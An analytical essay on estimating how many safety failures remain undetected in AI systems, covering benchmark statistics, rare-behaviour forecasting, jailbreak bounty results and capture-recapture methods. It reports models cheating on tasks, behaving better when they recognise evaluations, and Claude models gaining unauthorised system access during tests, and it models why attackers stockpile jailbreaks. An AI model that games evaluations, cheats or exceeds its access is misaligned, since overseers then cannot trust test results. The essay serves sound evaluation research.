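The rule holds only if the lab draws its tests at random from the requests it wants to make a claim about. Benchmark writers usually start from a few templates instead and write many variants of each, so a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within a family is 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2%. This is the same correction as for repeated runs of one AI reviewer.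 The correction is hard to apply after a clean result, because the lab can't estimate the correlation between failures when there are none. It has to take the correlation from other tests or assume a high one.

What the lab counts as one test also matters. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would care about that unreported rate, because it measures how often a response is harmful.

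### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper limit doesn't show how much safer a model looks after a clean result than before. For this, Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one of them half the other, and asks how much more likely a clean result is under the lower rate. Writing p for the higher rate, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the odds in favour of the higher of two failure rates by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after a test that finds no failures. The ratio is the probability of finding no failures at the higher rate divided by the probability at the lower rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. The same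 clean result is therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones.

The formula also gives the number of clean prompts a lab needs to reduce the odds by a chosen factor:

| Higher rate (the other is half of it) | Odds fall 2-fold | Odds fall 10-fold | Odds fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
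| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right factor depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, it needs the 100-fold column. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to test for a failure rate of 1% but not 0.1%.

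Kaur assumes that a lab could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. Even if none of them produced a failure, the result could not halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for failures rarer than that, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

The limit depends on the assumed ceiling of 100,000 prompts. A lab that checked ten million could lower it to about 1.4 in ten million. Automated tests are cheap enough to make this plausible, though ten million prompts that an AI model wrote from the same few instructions would be far from independent. The result also depends on which rates are compared. If the alternative to a 0.1% rate is no failures at all, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds of the 0.1% rate by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.3.

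Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true when comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, but misleading. A lab would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so even a single failure favours the lower rate, and a clean result favours it more. When one rate is twice the other, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the higher rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%. For very rare failures, a single failure roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result leaves them almost unchanged. And if the lab wants to know whether a model can produce a certain harmful answer, one reproducible failure is enough to show that it can.

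### Attack success is the wrong measure

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and a safe one in 10%. A campaign that doesn't break the model is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If ordinary prompts produced failures 0.1% of the time in the unsafe model and 0.05% in the safe one, a lab would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to get as much evidence.

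If the team instead breaks safe models 85% of the time and unsafe models still 90% of the time, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Even five failed campaigns in a row then shift the odds less than one did before. If the two rates are equal, the result carries no information. Because the evidence depends on how much the success rate differs between safe and unsafe models, Kaur objects to reporting only an attack success rate.

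The percentages are invented, and labs would have trouble measuring real ones. To learn how often its testers break an unsafe model, a lab needs a model it knows is unsafe, such as one with a planted flaw. In the AuditBench test, an AI agent with the best tool found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs. If such an agent never raised false alarms, a run that found nothing would divide the odds of a hidden behaviour by 2.4. At the 22% success rate for the hardest training methods, it would divide them by 1.3. How often testers "break" an acceptable model is harder to measure, because the lab would first have to establish that the model is acceptable.

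Kaur warns that a campaign counts as one test, however many prompts it contains. An expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer has run one test. To run a second, the lab needs a different person, or at least a fresh start with no shared notes.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A count of clean results doesn't show how likely each query was to produce a failure. AI models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion will both usually give a clean result, but the first is a million times more likely to produce the bad behaviour.

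Nobody can run a query a billion times to measure such a probability, but testers can calculate how likely a model is to write a particular harmful sentence without generating it. Language models compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and testers multiply the probabilities of the pieces that make up the sentence. Jones and colleagues used this method in most of their experiments on misuse.

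Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the sample gets larger. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that −log Q(n) should shrink as a power of n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. To estimate that factor, they take the ten highest probabilities in the test, convert each one to the score −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the scores against log n. They then extend the line to larger n to get the forecast.

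Here is a made-up example with 1,000 test queries:

| One query in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has an elicitation probability above | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 340 |
| | measured | measured | forecast | forecast | forecast |

The measured probabilities are 10 to the power of −8 and −6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter at the first step, so the forecast shrinks it by a quarter at every later one. None of the 1,000 test queries would have been at all likely to produce a harmful answer, yet with a million queries the lab should expect one that produces it about once in 340 attempts. From the whole set of probabilities, the lab can also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries, which is

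1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn).

The forecast is sensitive to noise. If the second measured value were 1 in 3.2 million instead of 1 in 1 million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 20,000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 of these, they forecast how two Claude models and the base models underlying them would respond to much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison they made forecasts with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors into factors:

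| What they forecast | Top-ten method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The top-ten method is clearly better, but a 50-fold error is large. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method did better with larger tests. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method, so the top-ten method tended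 to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

The probability of one exact sentence is an imperfect measure of danger, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by only about 1.5-fold on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the test had pushed the model over 50%, the error in the highest probability was again about 1.5-fold. Part of the improvement may be because these probabilities were much larger,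 which leaves less room for an error of many orders of magnitude.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. A lab that tests 1,000 queries and then answers a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales, but they could not check this because doing so would take as many queries as the deployment itself.

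Extending a smooth curve also can't reveal a separate group of much more effective queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no query that uses it, and the line through the ten highest scores would then not account for the trick. A forecast from Firefox's 2025 record would have failed for the same reason.

### Estimating risk without a bad example

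The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using a model's internal structure to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output. Testers would not need to find an input that causes such an output, or even a near miss.

Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are strongly active at once, and each feature is active for one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, all 20 are active with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too low to measure by testing. But this result depends entirely on independence, the same assumption that causes trouble when two teams search for the same failures. If the 20 features always occur together, the probability is one in a hundred. Features that researchers would connect with one kind of catastrophe seem quite likely to occur together.

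The proposed method therefore tracks the features through the neural network, which processes an input in layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates the distribution of the numbers after each layer in turn, for example with a bell curve in many dimensions that includes which numbers tend to rise together. The last layer belongs to a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the method's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is the probability of a 1.

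Each approximation adds some error, and a curve that fits typical inputs well may fit very badly at the extremes, where the catastrophes are. The Alignment Research Center calls finding a better measure of fit a major open problem and concedes that nobody knows how to build the detector. In its experiments, the approach had not beaten importance sampling methods, which test risky inputs more often than they occur in real use and then give each failure less weight. For example, if a lab tests one kind of input a thousand times as often as it appears in real use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

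Wu and Hilton, who took part in this research, published a related study in 2024. Jones and colleagues describe it as forecasting the probability that a model would produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word) on artificially generated prompts. That is very different from forecasting whether an AI agent will sabotage its user's work.

### Tests and real use

Like the Good-Turing estimate, all these calculations apply to deployment only if inputs in real use come from the distribution that the lab tested or specified. Kaur points out that without some assumption like this, a test that finds no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, since all the failures could be on inputs that the tests almost never include.

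Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same result. Some difference from ordinary use is expected, since the benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks. It is unknown whether they resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Jones and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing their test and "deployment" queries from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model, unlike their simulated ones.

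Even a perfect sample of real queries would not be enough if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Recent models do consider whether they are being tested. The UK institute AISI published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes.

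A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may not behave differently. But in the extreme case, where a model recognised 96% of tests and never failed in those, only about 21 of 520 clean prompts would be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be 13% instead of 0.57%. The lab could make up for this by running 25 times as many prompts. If the model recognised every test and always behaved well when it did, more prompts would not help, because none of them would show how it behaves outside tests.

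Some evidence suggests that the effect on behaviour can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task that tempted it to. The model cheated in 34% of runs normally, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If a similar fivefold reduction applied to the 520 prompts, the upper limit would rise to about 2.8%.

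Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI, and all six behaved worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. This may explain why peralice's line had such a strong effect, since it mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. A model that misunderstands a test may fail it for reasons that would never arise in real use.

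A lab therefore needs to know both how often its tests influence a model and in which direction. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested how well four models could distinguish evaluation from deployment, but even a precise measure of that ability wouldn't show how it affects behaviour. Anthropic looked for the effect in the internals of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the internal readings indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audits' failure rate for the effect. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that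 models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The Alignment Research Center suggests that estimating tail risk could help catch a model that behaves well only in tests. Such a model would sometimes mistake a test for real use, perhaps once in a billion times, so a red team would probably never see it fail. A good estimate could still show that the model was far more likely to cause a catastrophe than an honest one, but no one can yet make such estimates for a large model.

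For now, a more practical option is to sample from live traffic, where the model has no test to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment and using them to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. But the lab would get its first estimate only after release, and would have to update the forecast whenever attackers changed their methods.

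## Public bounties on an AI lab's misuse safeguards

A lab can learn about attackers' methods before release by running a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws. Anthropic has run several bounties on its Constitutional Classifiers and published unusually detailed results. These classifiers are AI models that screen users' messages to a Claude model and the model's replies, and block text that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples, which another AI model generates from a list of rules (the "constitution") about what to allow and block.

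### The first programme

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first programme, which Anthropic ran through the bounty company HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly from 800 applications, and 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to make a guarded Claude model answer ten questions about such weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

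A jailbreak is a technique for getting past an AI model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. To count as universal in this bounty, a technique had to produce answers to all ten questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. An AI grader measured each answer's detail against a list of key points.

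Participants submitted 113 reports. Anthropic and HackerOne set aside 17 as not applicable, 9 for attacking the wrong subject and 2 because a resubmission had replaced them, which left 85. None of these contained passing answers to all ten questions. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a fault in the software around the classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues don't count as a weakness of the classifiers themselves. An attacker could still exploit such a fault, so a lab estimating how many safeguard failures remain should include faults of this kind.

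The result also depends on Anthropic's threshold for success. Nine reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. In later programmes, Anthropic called a find high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions, which is almost the same share. Under that rule, the first programme, which recorded no universal jailbreaks, would have had nine high-risk finds. But when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had more than five passing answers. They also read some of the answers that had passed and judged many to be of little practical use. The system was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

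To estimate the total effort, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into time slots and counted those in which a participant sent at least one query. They chose the slot length so that the total for 69 participants matched the hours they had reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours for the whole programme, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the interval by repeatedly fitting the method to 45 of the respondents and predicting the total for the other 24. The nominal 99.9% interval contained the reported total only 90% of the time, so they reported it as a 90% interval. Few estimates in this field get such a check, but it can't correct for participants who exaggerated their hours.

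### Later systems

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of its misuse safeguards for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it. Four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline-universal one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four systems, starting with a new version of the original design. The intervals in the table account only for random variation in the number of finds.

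| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds that answered all eight questions | High-risk finds per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| The same, with a detector that reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

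Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the last system is the most robust. They may be right, but the numbers are small. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the last accounted for at most one of the 14 finds across the two systems.

For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants practice questions with the grading lists. It raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for techniques that worked on fewer questions. These changes may have led participants to find more universal jailbreaks or report fewer partial ones.

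A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system, using substantial effort and automated tools. No bounty participant found one, so an estimate of remaining universal jailbreaks based on the bounty's reports would have been zero.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific tasks. Within three days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found another way past the safeguards. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the bounty company 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on the model and that 11 worked on the first day.

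### Hours per jailbreak

UK AISI measures a safeguard's strength by how long experts take to break it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to Computer Weekly.

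A lab can use the time experts take to break its safeguards to judge how much effort an attack would require, but not how many jailbreaks exist. An expert might need ten minutes to break a system with one obvious hole and a week to break one with a thousand obscure holes.

Discovery times from a bounty can understate the average effort per find, because many participants never find anything. In the bounty on Anthropic's last system, the one high-risk find took 30 hours, but participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total, and that total is the average effort per find. With only one find, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours. UK AISI's figures don't leave out any unsuccessful effort, because its testers succeeded every time.

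One tester can also accomplish as much in an hour as another does in many. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that government testers could see the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. They also had daily contact with Anthropic during critical phases. Several hours of such testing may be more useful than hundreds of hours by a newcomer who sees only whether the system blocked a query.

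Even if every hour of testing were equally likely to turn up a universal jailbreak, finding none in 1,000 hours would be consistent, by the rule of three, with a rate of one every 330 hours. A few hundred people attacking a newly released model could put in 330 hours of effort in an hour.

### What duplicate reports would show

Bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, and staff often close later reports as duplicates. This saves money but removes data on which flaws more than one person found.

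Suppose participants submit 60 valid reports covering 30 different techniques. Fifteen techniques appear once, eight appear twice, and the other seven account for the remaining 29 reports. The chance that the next report describes a new technique is then about 15/60, or 25%, and Chao's lower bound on the number of techniques still unreported is 15² / (2 × 8), or about 14. If the programme keeps only the first report of each technique, all 30 techniques appear exactly once. The estimated chance of a new technique becomes 100%, and Chao's formula divides by zero because no technique appears twice.

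Keeping the duplicates helps only if participants work separately. Suppose five of the 15 techniques reported once had leaked to a chat group, and two more people had submitted each of them. The number of singletons would fall to 10, the estimated chance of a new technique to 14% and the lower bound to 6. The search would look more complete even though no one had found anything new.

Participants' findings can also overlap too much even when participants don't talk to each other. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six testing programmes and found that people with little time kept attacking the same kinds of risk because it was easy to succeed there. Harder areas might go completely untested. In Anthropic's first programme, more than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest.

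Variants have the opposite effect, because someone who finds a technique that works can often reword it indefinitely. If one participant submits a dozen versions of a technique and staff count each as a separate failure, they add 12 singletons, and the lower bound in the example rises from 14 to 46. Counting one failure per fix would help, but fixes to classifiers are rarely complete. For example, after the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A later success with the same technique could be the old failure or a new one.

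For Fable 5, the bounty found two jailbreaks and 0DIN's test found 11, but neither SC Media nor Hall says how many were on both lists. That number greatly affects the estimated total. If the lists counted the same kind of failure, which they may not, Chapman's formula would give a total of 35 with no jailbreaks in common, 17 with one and 11 with two.

### Changes in the system and in what counts

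A lab can't wait until a bounty ends to fix a serious jailbreak in a public product, so the safeguards may change during the bounty. Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier on 1 July, three weeks after the first release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that made another classifier block far fewer harmless requests. Reports from before and after such changes sample different sets of failures, even though the product has the same name.

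The definition of a failure can change too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes between minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets only these requests through. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor because much weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It also rejected a jailbreak that another researcher had published. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that, according to Anthropic, some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public.

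In July Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic points out that a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it means the count of failures can fall without anyone fixing them.

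Public bounties also miss failures on internal channels, such as the filter that Anthropic left off for its contractors.

### Jailbreaks that attackers keep

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a jailbreak loses value with use, because using it makes it easier for the lab to discover and fix. Attackers may therefore save their best jailbreaks for a more capable model, on which they would be worth more.

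The essay offers a simple model. Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, and AI capabilities double every d months. Each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting t months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is then

2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/d).

This is highest when

t = h/ln 2 − d,

or about 1.44h − d. If the result is negative, the attacker should not wait. The essay takes d to be 4.3 months, from measurements by the AI evaluation organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. The best wait then depends on how long the jailbreak lasts:

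| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | almost 7 years | 7.8 times |

Secret software vulnerabilities survive for a median of roughly five years, according to research the essay cites. If jailbreaks last that long, attackers have a strong reason to save them. If jailbreaks have a half-life of six months, the gain from saving them is only 20%, and an attacker who needs money soon would probably not wait.

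Hall gives some evidence on how long jailbreaks last. In 0DIN's catalogue, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The number halved about three and a half times over two releases, which implies a half-life of a little more than half the time between releases. At that rate, waiting would be worthwhile only if releases were more than five months apart, and Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 in less than three. But 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing, so 11 may be too low. More importantly, these are known jailbreaks, which labs have had a chance to train against. A secret one could last much longer, and nobody outside the groups that hold them can measure how long.

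The model also assumes that attackers plan ahead and save their jailbreaks for later, but at least some do not. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking seller called Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Trim may not have had the best jailbreaks, though, and according to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling them.

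In the model, an attacker either uses a jailbreak now or saves it. But an attacker who can use it with little risk that the lab will notice doesn't have to choose. The essay also lists two assumptions that could fail. Value might level off or grow faster than the model allows, and some labs may not fix the jailbreaks they learn about, which would give attackers less reason to hide them.

Occasional withholding has little effect on an estimate. Suppose a model has 30 failures, and each of two finders discovers half of them. If each finder independently withholds half of their discoveries among the ten most valuable failures, the two-finder formula still gives about 28. If neither ever reports any of those ten, it gives 20, and nothing in the reports shows that the ten exist. The withheld failures are also likely to be the most dangerous. A bounty can reduce withholding by paying more, but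 Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 may be far less than a universal jailbreak is worth to a criminal group.

### Stronger attackers

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how an attacker's ability affects its success. They had AI models try to talk other AI models into answering harmful requests, using four methods that imitate human testers. They removed the safety training from 22 attacker models and set them against 29 targets, forming over 600 pairs. They tested each pair on 50 requests and counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts produced a harmful answer.

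An attacking model's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Against a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores and fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues fitted this relationship with an S-shaped curve, in which the logarithm of the odds of success changes in proportion to the gap.

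Four of Meta's early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, so capability is not the only influence. The study also measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many different failures they found, and most of the targets were models without separate classifiers. It is still good evidence that the chance of catching a failure depends on the attacker as well as on the failure.

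On an S-shaped curve, a modest improvement in the attacker can completely change the result of a bounty. If each of 50 attack campaigns has a 1% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that all of them fail. If a new attacker model multiplies the odds of success by 20 against the same safeguards, each campaign has a 17% chance, and about eight of the 50 would succeed on average.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that any attacker of fixed ability, such as a human, will become less effective as target models improve. But bounty participants can become more capable by using the latest AI models, as some did in Anthropic's first programme. A bounty that finds no failures is therefore evidence only of how the safeguards hold up against that month's attackers. A better attacker model can make the result out of date, as new finders did to Firefox's record in 2026.

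### What a programme would have to record

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting the results of such tests. Only half of the six programmes they reviewed had published specific examples of harmful behaviour. They propose a list of questions that each programme should answer, including which version of the model people tested, who took part, what tools they had and how much time and computing power they used. A lab that wants to estimate undetected failures would need to answer these for every participant, and would also need records that the list leaves out:

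- Every valid report, including duplicates, with the time it arrived and a label for the technique.
- The effort of each participant, including those who found nothing, in queries as well as hours.
- Every failed attempt, so that the lab can see what people tried before they succeeded.
- The exact version of the model, classifiers and settings behind each attempt.
- The AI models and other tools that each participant used, and any techniques they got from someone else.

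Anthropic probably has much of this data already. Its usage logs contain participants' queries, and its later programmes required participants to document how they developed their attacks and estimate the time they spent. The main figure it has not published is how many people independently found each technique.

A lab could get that count by running a bounty in closed rounds. It would freeze one version in a test environment, keep all reports secret until the round ended and pay for every valid report, including duplicates. The first programme paid out $95,000 in total, so the extra cost would be small for a large lab. Paying for duplicates would tempt people to share techniques with friends, which would make the estimate too low. Failed attempts can help expose this sharing, because someone who discovers a technique usually fails many times first, while someone who copies it may succeed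 on the first try.

If a bounty finds one universal jailbreak or none, even perfect records would not give a useful estimate of how many remain undetected. The method needs more discoveries, so a lab would have to apply it to narrower jailbreaks, which are more common, and the estimate would cover only those.

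## One lab's findings put through every method

Suppose an AI lab asks three teams to search one frozen version of its system for a month. The teams work separately, and the lab counts two reports as one failure if the same fix would close both. It has also planted 12 faults. This example uses invented numbers throughout:

| Found by | Failures |
|---|---|
| A only | 9 |
| B only | 7 |
| C only | 5 |
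| A and B, but not C | 5 |
| A and C, but not B | 3 |
| B and C, but not A | 2 |
| All three | 1 |

A found 18 failures, B found 15 and C found 11. Together they found 32 different failures, 21 of them singletons, and caught 8 of the 12 planted faults.

### Five estimates that roughly agree

Each method gives an estimate of the failures left. The last column allows only for chance in who found what, using standard approximations.

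| Method | Calculation | Left | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of A and B | 18 × 15 / 6 − 32 | 13 | 1 to 53 |
| Three-list model | (9 × 7 × 5 × 1) / (5 × 3 × 2) | 10.5 | 0 to 230 |
| First-order jackknife | 21 × 2/3 | 14 | 5 to 23 |
| Chao's lower bound | 2/3 × 21² / (2 × 10) | 15 | 5 to 44 |
| Planted faults | 32 × 12 / 8 − 32 | 16 | 4 to 60 |

The agreement between the estimates is weak evidence, because the first four all use the same seven counts. Only the planted faults add new information, and there are just 12 of them. A lab that looked only at the estimates would probably still report that about 14 failures remain.

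The three-list estimate is proportional to the number of failures that all three teams found, which is one. If that number were two, the estimate would be 21, and if it were zero, the estimate would be zero. The overlap estimate depends on which pair of teams the lab picks. With A and C, the estimate is 17.5 remaining failures, and with B and C it is 23.

The jackknife has the narrowest range, but that range doesn't account for the method's usual error. In the trial on NASA documents, the jackknife's median estimate for three reviewers was 28% too low. If it is equally low here, the true total is 64 and 32 failures are left, which is above the range.

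### Thirty failures that no team can reach

Now suppose the system has 30 more failures, all on an internal channel that none of the teams can access, like the contractor channel where Anthropic's filter was off. The seven counts and all the estimates stay the same. If 13 is the correct estimate for undetected failures the teams could reach, the total left is 43.

The planted faults don't reveal the problem, because the lab planted them where the teams were looking. If it had planted eight more faults on the internal channel, the teams would have caught 8 of 20 and the estimate would have risen to 48. But a lab that thought to plant faults there would probably have sent a team there too.

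Testing can also miss failures because nobody would recognise them. Böhme (2018) points out in *Assurance in Software Testing* that statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of vulnerability that a test can detect. A fuzzer that checks for memory errors may trigger, but not detect, a flaw that gives an attacker extra privileges. Similarly, testers without training in biology might get a dangerous answer from a model and record it as harmless.

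Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models could reach the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If none of Anthropic's usual testers was checking those transcripts for real attacks, an overlap estimate based on their findings would not have included these incidents.

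### A range for dependence between teams

A lab can't measure dependence from its own lists, but it can calculate how much dependence would matter. A and B share 6 failures, A found 12 that B missed, and B found 9 that A missed. If their finds are independent, both missed 12 × 9 / 6 = 18. C has found 5 of those, which leaves 13. An odds ratio other than 1 multiplies the 18:

| Odds ratio between A and B | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
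|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by both | 18 | 27 | 36 | 54 | 180 |
| Left after C's 5 finds | 13 | 22 | 31 | 49 | 175 |

An odds ratio of 3 raises the estimate from 13 to 49. A lab that allows for chance and for any odds ratio from 1 to 3 gets a range from about 1 to 170.

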